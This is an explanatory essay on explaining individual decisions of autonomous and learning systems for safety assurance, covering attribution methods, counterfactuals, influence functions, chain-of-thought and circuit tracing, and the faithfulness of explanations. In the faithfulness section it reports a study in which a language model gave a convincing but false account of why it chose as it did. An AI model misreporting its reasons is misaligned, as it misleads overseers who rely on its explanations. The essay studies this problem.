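# Why Individual Decisions Are Explained in the Assurance of Autonomous and Learning Systems

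## Assurance, learning systems and the purposes of explaining a decision

Explaining an individual decision of an autonomous or learning system means saying why the system produced a particular output in particular circumstances. Suppose a self-driving car detects pedestrians by sending camera images to a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into categories. The developers trained this classifier on labelled pictures instead of writing rules for it. A man steps off the kerb in front of a parked bus. The classifier labels him as part of an advertisement on the side of the bus, and the car does not brake. The developers, the regulator who approved the car, the accident investigator and the man himself all need to know why, for different reasons.

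Their questions belong to assurance, the work of establishing justified confidence that a system behaves safely and as intended in its context of use. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes assurance as gathering evidence and arranging it in a logical argument, so that decision makers can see how much confidence a system deserves. The argument and its evidence form an assurance case, called a safety case when it concerns safety. An assurance case does not guarantee that the system will behave as intended. It should also include unfavourable evidence, and Dstl warns that testers who have found none have probably not looked hard enough.

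Much of the evidence comes from verification and validation. Verification compares a system with its specification, the written statement of what it must do, while validation compares it with what its users need. Brakes that stop a car within the specified distance pass verification, but they can still fail validation if the specification covers only dry roads.

### Why learning systems strain assurance

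With conventional software, engineers break a broad requirement into precise ones and write code to meet each, so a reviewer can trace the requirement forward to the code or the code back to the requirement. This is not possible for a pedestrian classifier, because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. The developers have a broad requirement (detect pedestrians) and a large collection of labelled pictures. Dstl treats such training data as a partial expression of the requirements. But the examples do not specify what should happen in cases unlike them, which the classifier also has to handle. A verifier therefore has nothing exact to check against in many of the situations that matter.

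The verifier also cannot rely on inspecting the product, because a trained neural network consists of numerical weights that reveal very little about its behaviour. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) add in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that a network might use features no human would, so it would remain difficult to interpret even if people could inspect it. Noise too faint for a person to notice can cause some image classifiers to make errors.

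*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) treats justified confidence in machine learning as a core part of the safety case for systems that depend on it. McDermid and colleagues doubt that the assurance of machine learning will become as rigorous as that of conventional software, and they think explanation may therefore take on a larger role. Because autonomy transfers decisions from people to machines, they see showing how the machine reaches those decisions as one way to gain confidence in the transfer. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) still describes gaps that engineers would have to close before AI-based autonomous systems reached the integrity of conventional safety-critical systems.

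### Local, global and post-hoc explanations

A local explanation accounts for one output from one input, such as why a model classified the man in a particular image as an advertisement. A global explanation accounts for how a model behaves over all its inputs, such as how much the background behind a figure usually matters. Engineers can sometimes build a global explanation from many local ones. However, in *Opening the Black-Box*, a review of explanation methods in satellite and aerial imaging, Höhl, Obadic and colleagues (2024) caution that simple aggregation gives wrong results with some methods.

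Some models need no separate explanation. A patient reader can follow a small decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, and see both how it works in general and why it gave a particular answer. Ward, in *Interpretability techniques*, calls such a model transparent. A deep neural network is not transparent, so engineers apply a separate method after training to produce a post-hoc explanation. This explanation is often an approximation of the model, so the two can disagree. McDermid and colleagues report that local methods are far more common than global ones for complex models.

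### York's four purposes and their source

*Explainability*, part of the University of York's guidance on assuring autonomous systems, sets the objective that people can get an explanation of a system's decisions when they require one. It gives four reasons for this objective. The first is to *justify* a particular decision, because the assurance process or a regulator may demand a justification. This is the only reason that involves anyone outside the development team. The second is to *correct* errors such as misclassifications during training, because developers may need to know why an error occurred to remove it. The third is to *improve* performance, since explanations can help developers find the most effective way to do so. The fourth is to *discover* which parameters or characteristics significantly affect what the system learns.

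The list almost certainly goes back to Adadi and Berrada's *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018), a survey of research on explainable AI. Ward's companion guidance for York lists the survey as its first reference, and three of the four names are the same in both lists. The fourth is "correct" in York's list and "control" in Adadi and Berrada's. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) summarises "control" as understanding a system's behaviour to debug vulnerabilities and potential flaws.

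Control in that sense is broader than correction because it covers vulnerabilities that have not yet caused an error. An engineer seeking control of the pedestrian classifier would look for the problem with buses before any pedestrian was at risk. Correction starts from a known mistake, which on York's definition is found during training. By replacing "control" with "correction", York leaves out prevention and any oversight of the system once it is in use. The resulting task is definite, since a developer can check after the repair whether the error has gone. "Control" had no such fixed meaning, and teachers who adapted the survey have interpreted it differently. *Interpretation Goals*, a set of lecture slides from LMU in Munich, has "understand and control individual predictions", while Christoph Molnar, in *Goals of Interpretability*, takes control to mean debugging and treats it as part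 of improvement.

Molnar has a point, because York's definition of correcting gives better performance as the aim. Correction and improvement are distinct purposes only if correction starts from a particular wrong decision and improvement starts from an overall level of performance that someone wants to raise.

York also changed the meaning of "discover", which is easier to miss because the name stayed the same. For Adadi and Berrada, as Carloni and colleagues summarise them, people discover things about the world by learning from machines the relationships and patterns the machines have found. York uses the word for discovering what influences the learning process and whether that process is working. Both changes shift the list's focus towards the engineers who build the system.

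Engineers are the main users of explanations, judging by the practice Jessica Newman describes in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*. In a 2020 study of 20 organisations, most uses of explanation methods supported internal engineering, chiefly as sanity checks and to find spurious correlations. Höhl and colleagues sorted the imaging papers in their field by Adadi and Berrada's four reasons for explanation, and found that control was much more common than the others and justification was rare. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, says instead that most research effort goes into justification, and that control and improvement are secondary. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because Zerilli is describing what the research is meant to enable, whereas the organisations and the imaging papers show how people used the methods.

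### Six purposes, and the people who have them

McDermid and colleagues begin with people outside the development team, whom they divide into eight classes of stakeholder: prediction-recipients, end users, expert users, regulators, service providers, accident investigators, lawyers and courts, and insurers. A mortgage applicant, for example, is a prediction-recipient, who is affected by the output but does not use the system. A doctor is an expert user, who may have to answer for the consequences of using the system but whose own health is not at stake. A car driver is an end user, who both uses the system and is affected by it.

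McDermid and colleagues identify six purposes of explanation, based on their experience of working with developers, industry and regulators. *Clarity* about the model or its outputs is needed for the other five. *Compliance* means establishing whether a system meets law, regulation or best practice. *Confidence* in a prediction is necessary before a doctor, for example, acts on it. *Consent and control* concerns people's autonomy, as when a driver has to understand a car's request to take over well enough to do so. *Challenge* means contesting a particular output, such as a refused loan. *Continual improvement* means that developers update systems, with help from investigators and regulators. McDermid and colleagues offer the six as a starting point and would like empirical studies to test them.

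York's "justify" corresponds roughly to compliance, and "correct" and "improve" both fall under continual improvement. The remaining entries match badly. York's list has no entry for the doctor deciding whether to rely on a prediction, the driver taking over or the applicant disputing a refusal, though the applicant may well be asking for the same justification that York wants developers to be able to give. "Control" returns in the six, but it now means a person's control over the machine and over their own affairs, which is not what Adadi and Berrada meant. The six also have no separate entry for discovering what influences learning, and they combine correcting a single error with improving performance generally.

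Explaining decisions to increase confidence requires care. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, a psychological study of how people rely on AI, draws on evidence that explanations can make users more confident in outputs without making their judgements more accurate. An assurance case needs justified confidence, so confidence gained this way does not support it.

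The clearest gap in York's four purposes is accident investigation. "Justify" does not cover it, because a justification shows that a decision met its standard, and an investigator has to find out what happened even when every component met its standard. "Correct" does not cover it either, since York confines it to training. Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, another part of York's guidance, does list accident and incident investigation among the occasions for local explanation. McDermid and colleagues treat investigators as a separate class and assign them the purposes of clarity, compliance and continual improvement.

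The table below follows McDermid and colleagues, except for the developer's row, which draws mainly on York. The last column gives the nearest of York's four purposes.

| Who asks | When | Purpose among the six | Nearest of York's four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | During training and testing | Continual improvement | Correct, improve, discover |
| Regulator | Before approving the system | Confidence, compliance | Justify |
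| Accident investigator | After an incident | Clarity, compliance, continual improvement | None |
| User (a doctor or driver) | At the time of the decision | Consent and control, challenge; for the doctor also confidence | None |
| Affected person | At the time of the decision, or later in a dispute | Challenge | Justify |

People who want explanations differ in what they ask as well as when they ask it. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, contrast system builders, who ask whether the system is working as intended, with people subject to its decisions, who ask whether they were treated fairly and what they could do differently next time. Gilpin, Testart and colleagues (2019) call the explanations that experts seek for debugging and validation "inside" explanations, and those that society asks for "outside" explanations. They find that existing methods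 suit the experts much better.

### One missed pedestrian

Suppose engineers apply a post-hoc method to the image of the man and the bus, and find that the painted panel behind him counted heavily against the label "pedestrian". This finding is of some use for all four of York's purposes, but isn't enough on its own for any of them.

A regulator who wants a decision justified can learn from an explanation method what influenced the output, but not whether the decision was acceptable. To judge that, the regulator needs to know what detection rate the car had to achieve, whether it achieved that rate in streets like this one, and how the developers weighed missing a real person against braking for a poster. McDermid and colleagues observe that a car's developers may accept many false alarms in order to miss fewer people. If these developers instead accepted a higher risk of missing people to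 spare passengers sudden stops, they have to defend that choice themselves, because explanation methods describe the model, not the reasons for building it that way.

To correct the error, the developers need to connect the panel to something they can change. Perhaps they had added hundreds of bus advertisements to the training data, all labelled "not a pedestrian", but hardly any pictures of real people standing in front of buses. They could sensibly add more pictures of people in front of buses, retrain the system, and test it on the original image and others like it.

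To improve the system, the team needs to know how often each cause leads to a missed pedestrian. If bus panels account for three in every thousand misses and darkness for four hundred, the team should spend its time on night-time images, however vivid the case of the man and the bus. Explaining his image alone cannot reveal these proportions, so the team also has to explain a good sample of the other misses.

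When the purpose is discovery, correct decisions matter too. The classifier may be relying on background everywhere, recognising people on pavements partly because of the pavement. Its test scores would still look fine as long as people in the test pictures also tended to be on pavements. One local explanation can raise this suspicion, but confirming it or ruling it out requires a global explanation or many local ones.

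The accident investigator needs different material, because the classifier is only one component of the car. The investigator will want to know how fast the car was going, whether another sensor had detected the man, and what warning the driver received. Even the finding about the panel depends on someone having kept the image and the version of the classifier that processed it.

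## What kinds of explanation can be given for one decision

The engineers who traced the missed pedestrian to the painted panel had asked which parts of the image mattered. They could also have asked what would have had to be different for the classifier to recognise a pedestrian, or which training pictures led it to respond as it did. Researchers have built separate methods for each question, and answering one does not answer the others. Language models allow two more kinds of explanation, one based on the reasoning they write out and the other on their internal steps, some of which researchers can now follow.

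### Which inputs mattered

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to one output. One way to get these scores is to hide parts of the input and see how the output changes. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which builds on this idea and works on any classifier.

LIME divides the picture of the man and the bus into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies of the image, greys out a random selection of patches in each, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a linear model, a weighted sum, that predicts the classifier's score from which patches are visible. Copies close to the original count for more in the fit. The linear model's weights are the explanation. A large negative weight on the painted panel would mean that the score for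 "pedestrian" tended to rise when the panel was greyed out.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the original classifier, $z$ is an altered copy of the input $x$, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches remain. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the copy gets further from the original. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the number of patches or words in the explanation so that a person can understand it.

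This simple model can explain a decision only in terms of the features it uses. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of patches can explain that label, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. A weighted sum also fails when the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the input, for example when two features matter only in combination.

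Shapley values handle combinations more systematically. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In an explanation the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. The value for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are available. The formula is less forbidding than it looks. Imagine adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of those changes.

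Take an invented car that computes a score from its radar and its camera, and brakes when the score exceeds 0.5.

| Signals present | Score | Does the car brake? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | No |
| Radar alone | 0.30 | No |
| Camera alone | 0.40 | No |
| Both | 0.90 | Yes |

Two signals can be added in only two orders. If the radar comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30, a gain of 0.20. If it comes after the camera, it raises the score from 0.40 to 0.90, a gain of 0.50. Its value is the average of these gains, 0.35. The camera gains 0.30 when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes second, so its value is 0.45. The two values sum to 0.80, the difference between the score with both signals and the score with none.

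Of that 0.80, 0.30 appears only when both signals are present. Their separate gains of 0.20 and 0.30 would have raised the score only to 0.60. The Shapley formula splits the joint gain equally between the signals. That is a reasonable convention for sharing credit, but a reader can't tell from the two final numbers that there was a joint gain.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought Shapley values and several earlier methods, including LIME, into one framework called SHAP. All of these methods explain an output as a starting value plus one contribution per feature. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together: the contributions must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must have a contribution of zero, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that including the feature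 adds at least as much to the output as before, whichever other features are present.

The braking example shows how LIME can break the first condition. If each missing signal halves a sample's weight in the fit, the best-fitting weighted sum gives the radar 0.40 and the camera 0.50, and puts the score with both signals at about 0.87 instead of 0.90. Lundberg and Lee derived a different weighting rule, which makes the same kind of fit match the model exactly with both signals and with none. This version, which they call Kernel SHAP, gives the radar 0.35 and the camera 0.45.

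Most real models cannot run with a blank feature, so somebody also has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. SHAP replaces the unknown features with an average over the data, which makes the starting value the model's average output. Ideally the average would include only values consistent with the known features: if an applicant is 19, the employment histories used should be ones a 19-year-old could have. That is hard to compute, so practitioners often assume that the features are independent, and the model ends up scoring some applicants who could not exist. Another difficulty is that twenty features have more than a million subsets, so practical tools estimate Shapley values by sampling or exploit the structure of a particular type of model.

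For neural networks, explanations can be computed with less computation from the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input changes by a tiny amount. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used it in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) to produce saliency maps, which highlight the pixels of one image that matter most to one class. But a feature can matter a great deal while its gradient is zero. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan describe a network with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input does, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is 1.

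Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$. The baseline is meant to carry no information, like a black image. The attribution for feature $i$ is

$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the flat example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and zero along the second half. Its average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the full change in output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. A computer approximates the integral with a sum, usually of 20 to 300 gradients, and an engineer can check the approximation by testing whether the attributions add up to that difference.

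DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, needs only one backward pass through the network. It also starts from a reference input. For every neuron, it takes the difference between the activation on the actual input and on the reference, then passes credit for those differences back, layer by layer, to the inputs. DeepLIFT divides the whole change in a neuron's output by the whole change in its input, rather than measuring the response to a tiny change as a gradient does, so a flat stretch does not reduce the credit to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that produce identical outputs on every input, because its attributions depend on each network's internal structure. But McDermid and colleagues report that it approximates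 integrated gradients well in most situations, and its speed is useful when many decisions need explaining.

Even methods with sound mathematical foundations can disagree on a very simple case. Suppose the output is the smaller of two signals, which have values of 1 and 3 and baselines of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the signal of 1, because it is the smaller one along the whole line from the baseline. Shapley values give each signal half, because the output is zero unless both are present. Shrikumar and colleagues regard giving all the credit to one signal as misleading, since both are needed, and they added a rule to DeepLIFT for such cases. Sundararajan and colleagues think preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. An engineer who wants to raise the output should work on the smaller signal, while one who worries about losing a sensor has to consider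 both, so neither answer seems better for every purpose.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for integrated gradients by listing properties that any attribution should have and showing that their method stood out among those that have them. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give new sets of axioms that do uniquely identify the method. A user can learn from these proofs what a method guarantees, but not which guarantees a given purpose requires.

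### What would have changed the outcome

In the braking example, removing the radar lowers the score to 0.40 and removing the camera lowers it to 0.30. Both scores are below the threshold of 0.5, so losing either sensor stops the car from braking. The Shapley values of 0.35 and 0.45 do not show this, because they divide the score between the sensors without regard to the threshold. If the threshold were 0.35, the Shapley values would be the same, but the car would still brake without its radar. A counterfactual explanation does depend on the threshold, because it identifies a change that would reverse the decision.

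Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell brought counterfactuals into machine learning with *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Their explanations have the form "if your income had been £3,000 higher, the bank would have approved the loan". To find one, a computer keeps the model fixed and searches for an altered input $x'$ that gets the desired output $y'$ and stays close to the original $x$:

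$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The squared term pushes the model's output towards the target, and the distance $d$ keeps the altered input near the original. In practice, the computer solves the problem repeatedly, raising $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the target. The recipient can use the result without knowing anything about the model's internal logic.

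An explanation that describes the closest case with a different prediction depends on how closeness is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and law school entrance exam score. For one student with an average of 3.7, an exam score of 48 and an above-average prediction, they looked for the smallest change that would have made the prediction average. With ordinary squared distance, the answer was a grade-point average of −1.6, which is impossible, and an exam score of 45.9. This distance treats one grade point as equal to one exam point, although exam scores vary far more. When they instead divided each change by the feature's typical spread in the data and added up the absolute changes, the answer was an exam score of 32.4 with the grades unchanged.

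Their second answer is also sparse, meaning that it changes few features. People find sparse counterfactuals easier to understand and usually easier to act on. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) treats sparsity as a distance that counts the features that change. Sparsity can conflict with ordinary closeness, since one large change may be harder to achieve than three small ones.

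A close and sparse counterfactual may still be implausible. Changing each feature separately can produce advice to get another degree and become younger. The problem is worse with images, because the nearest image that gets a different label may differ from the original only by invisible noise. Security researchers call such images adversarial examples and find them with much the same mathematics. If the classifier missed a man in front of the bus, this kind of search could return an image that looks identical to the original but that the classifier labels "pedestrian". The image would be a correct counterfactual, but an investigator would learn little from it except that the classifier is fragile. Wachter and colleagues accept that the altered input must come from a possible world as well as a nearby one, and that researchers would have to learn to describe the space of realistic images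 before counterfactuals could explain image classifiers reliably.

One counterfactual method ignores that changing one feature in real life usually changes others. One defence of this is that some people want to check their records for mistakes. If a lender has typed in the wrong income, the error has not altered the applicant's age or savings, so it is sensible to treat the features as independent. This defence is weaker for an applicant who is planning what to do next. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore filter out counterfactuals that violate known causal relationships. They also let users set limits, such as a maximum income, or name the features they can change.

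Their main contribution is diversity. A single counterfactual might tell an applicant to pay a different rent, which is no use to someone who cannot move. Their system, DiCE, searches for several counterfactuals together and minimises

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{yloss}\bigl(f(c_i),y\bigr)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}d(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det(K)$$

The $c_i$ are the $k$ counterfactuals. The first term penalises those that fail to get the desired decision $y$, the second penalises distance from the original, and the third rewards variety. Each entry of the matrix $K$ is $1/(1+d(c_i,c_j))$, which is large when two counterfactuals are alike. The determinant is zero for two identical counterfactuals and 0.75 for two that are a distance of 1 apart. Pushing the counterfactuals apart tends to move some of them further from the person they are meant to help. The experiments in *Scaling Guarantees*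 also showed this trade-off between variety and closeness.

Mothilal and colleagues also point out that changing the most important feature may not be enough to flip a decision, and that nobody may be able to change it. Counterfactuals are just as easy to misread. When the counterfactuals for black law students included a change of race, they showed that the prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the prediction is independent of race, because it describes only one way to get a different decision, and the model may use race in others.

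### Which training data produced it

Unlike attributions and counterfactuals, which take the model as given, influence functions trace a decision back to the model's training examples. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) ask how a prediction would have changed if one training example had been missing. The direct way to find out is to delete the example, retrain the model and compare the predictions, but doing this for each of a million examples would take a million training runs. Koh and Liang therefore adapted a method from statistics that estimates the change without retraining.

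Training chooses the parameters $\hat\theta$ that make the average loss, or error, over all $n$ examples as small as possible. Suppose one example $z$ receives a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The parameters then shift at the rate

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$ captures how strongly the example pulls on the parameters, and in which direction. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how firmly the training data hold the parameters in place, so its inverse is large in directions where they hold them loosely. Deleting an example means changing its weight by $-1/n$, and the predicted shift in the parameters is therefore $-1/n$ times this rate. To get the effect on one decision, Koh and Liang multiply by the gradient of the loss on that decision:

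$$\mathcal{I}(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

If the result is positive, giving the training example more weight would make the model do worse on the test case.

The average, a very simple model, shows how the formula works and where it goes wrong. For the numbers 1, 2 and 9, the value that minimises the average of half the squared errors is the mean, 4. For the number 9, the gradient is 4 − 9 = −5 and the Hessian is 1, so the rate is 5. Deleting the 9 changes its weight by −1/3, so by the formula the mean should move by about −1.67. It actually moves by −2.5, to 1.5.

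The error arises because the formula extrapolates linearly from a tiny change in weight, but deleting one of three examples is a large change. The exact shift here is $5\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, which influence functions approximate as $5\epsilon$. Equivalently, the formula uses a Hessian that still includes the 9, even though that example has been deleted. With $n$ examples, the formula captures a fraction $(n-1)/n$ of the true shift, which is two thirds here and 99.9 per cent with a thousand examples.

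Koh and Liang compared the formula's predictions with the results of retraining a simple linear classifier on 55,000 images from a standard set of handwritten digits. The predicted and actual effects of removing single images matched closely. They also found influential examples that a search for similar-looking images would miss. For example, in a classifier that separated 1s from 7s, some training images of a 7 made it less likely that a particular test image of a 7 would be recognised as one.

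The approximation also becomes less accurate when many examples are removed at once. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that the predicted effects of removing large groups correlated well with the actual effects, even when the predicted magnitudes were badly wrong. An engineer could therefore use such estimates to rank groups of data, such as pictures from different suppliers, but should not rely on the magnitudes. Their theory also shows that the correlation need not hold in general.

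Large neural networks violate the formula's assumptions. Engineers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, and the Hessian is too big to compute exactly. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested what the formula finds in language models under these conditions. They removed from the training text all the sentences they could find that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact, and retrained to confirm that the model had learned it from those sentences. Then they checked whether influence functions identified those sentences. Results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten top-ranked training sentences contained the construction. For reflexives such as "himself", the best figure was 30 per cent, while a keyword search found them every time.

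When Sindlinger and colleagues asked about facts such as Paris being the capital of France, 66 per cent of the Wikipedia sentences ranked as most influential mentioned only one of the two names, and only 19 per cent mentioned both. An influential training example is therefore often not a source for the answer, and a developer who reads the list as a set of citations will misunderstand it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several findings that estimates of influence for language models correspond only weakly to what happens when researchers remove or reweight the data.

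A newer approach avoids the Hessian by differentiating through the whole training run, step by step. The result, called a metagradient, gives the effect on one output of a tiny change in each training example's weight. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the leading method, Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025), as predicting the effect of removing data almost perfectly. Explaining each new output takes about as much computation as training the model, so nobody would use the method for every refused loan, but it might be acceptable for one fatal accident. The method also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and its result applies to one particular run, with its random choices fixed.

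### Written reasoning and circuit tracing

A language model gives its decisions as text and can explain them in text too. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that models solved more problems when their prompts included examples worked out step by step. Developers have since trained models to write long passages of reasoning before they answer. A model that assesses loan applications might write that the repayments would take up half the applicant's income, that the bank's limit is a third, and that it should therefore refuse the loan.

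When a model writes out its reasons for refusing an application, it explains the refusal as a person would, on grounds that the applicant could dispute. No other method in use gives reasons in this form. But the model produces these reasons word by word, just as it produces the answer, and they may not match the process that led to the refusal. Reasoning that comes before the answer becomes part of the input for the words that follow, so it can affect the decision. An engineer can test this by editing a step and letting the model continue. An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it.

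Circuit tracing examines the computation that produces a language model's words. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic describe the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Individual neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers train a substitute for part of the network. The substitute is made of units called features, which are rarely active and often correspond to a recognisable concept. For one prompt, the researchers then draw a graph of which features were active and how strongly each contributed to the others and to the next word. They add correction terms for whatever the substitute misses, so that its output on that prompt equals the original model's. Finally, they prune the graph until a person can read it.

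In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from "Dallas" to features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

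This method explains only the score of one candidate for the next word (or part of a word), on one prompt, as computed in the substitute with its corrections, which is much narrower than a decision. To explain a refusal letter of hundreds of words, a researcher has to pick the word where the decision seems to happen. The original graphs also did not explain the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words it draws on at each point. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by breaking down attention at each point into contributions from pairs of features. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) instead trained models with nearly all connections set to zero, so that the remaining circuits were small enough to follow. These circuits explain how a model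 performs a whole task, such as closing a quotation mark in computer code, so they are closer to global explanation.

### Choices that change the answer

All these methods require the user to make choices, and a reader who sees only the resulting chart may not know what they were. The choice of baseline often matters most. Integrated gradients multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so when the baseline is a black image, black pixels receive an attribution of zero. If the man in front of the bus wore a black coat, the coat could not appear in the explanation, however much it affected the classifier.

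For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and the average. Suppose a lender's model adds 0.01 to the score for every £1,000 of income, and an applicant earns £30,000. If the average income of all applicants is £40,000, the applicant's income contributes −0.10 compared with that group. If the average among refused applicants is £25,000, it contributes +0.05 compared with them. Both figures are correct, so whether low income was a reason for the refusal depends on the comparison group. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against, and sometimes to try several references.

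A distance measure reflects assumptions about what is easy to change. By default, DiCE treats any change of category as a distance of 1, so getting a new degree counts as the same distance as moving to a new type of job. Mothilal and colleagues recognize that degrees are hard to get and let users assign their own weights, but someone has to choose those weights. LIME also needs a distance measure to decide how much each altered copy should count.

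The choice of features affects the explanation even when the model stays the same. Suppose the car's camera signal consists of two frames and is useless unless both arrive. If an engineer lists the frames separately, there are three features instead of two, and the Shapley formula gives each frame 0.25 and the radar 0.30. The radar's share falls from 0.35 only because the engineer described the camera in more detail. McDermid and colleagues give a similar warning about perturbation methods, whose results depend heavily on which features the user alters together.

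The explanation also depends on which output is explained. If an engineer explains the car's decision instead of its score, counting braking as 1 and not braking as 0, the radar and the camera each get ½, and the camera is no longer credited with more than the radar. A car that brakes when it has either signal would give the same split, although it is far safer than this one if a sensor fails.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could exploit this freedom by picking whichever method supports the claim they want to make about the influence of data, even after other methods gave negative results. An assurance team can reduce this risk by committing to its choices before it sees any results. Ward similarly recommends defining what people need explained before selecting a technique to explain it.

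Ward also separates the learned model from the logic of the system around it, and this may be the most important choice for an autonomous system. Most of these methods explain a number that a model produces. In a car, other software uses that number, along with speed, road conditions and the state of the sensors, to choose an action. An engineer who sets the radar input to "no signal" learns that the score falls to 0.40, below the braking threshold of 0.5. But on the road, a dead radar might trigger a fault routine that slows the car and alerts the driver, so the car could stop in time even if the score never reached the threshold.

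## When an explanation is true of the system

Two explanations of the same refused loan can differ and both be correct if they use different comparison groups. Other explanations are wrong about the model. An explanation is faithful if it is true of how the system reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), warn against confusing the two. They give the example of a program that learns to write explanations by imitating ones that people wrote. Its explanations will sound right, but nothing in its training ties them to the model they are supposed to explain.

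### Faithful, plausible, stable and complete

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe a convincing explanation that was false. They gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to drive on and explained that it would avoid active measures because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. A rule against active measures would have made it drive on both times.

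An explanation can also be faithful but hard to believe. Suppose the pedestrian classifier missed the man in front of the bus because compression had left a faint, regular pattern on his coat in the image. An engineer who reports this may struggle to persuade anyone, because people can't see the pattern and the painted panel seems a more likely cause. Plausibility may still be weak evidence of faithfulness. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between the two in language models' explanations, though the sample was small and another language model judged the plausibility.

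An explanation method is stable if similar inputs get similar explanations, but a faithful explanation sometimes has to change abruptly. Take a model whose output is the smaller of two signals. When the signals are 2.9 and 3.1, a slight increase in the first raises the output and a slight increase in the second does nothing. When they are 3.1 and 2.9, only an increase in the second raises the output. A method that gave nearly the same explanation for both inputs would be wrong about at least one of them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a similar result, proved by Fokkema and colleagues, that attribution methods whose scores vary smoothly can fail to show people close to a decision boundary what to change.

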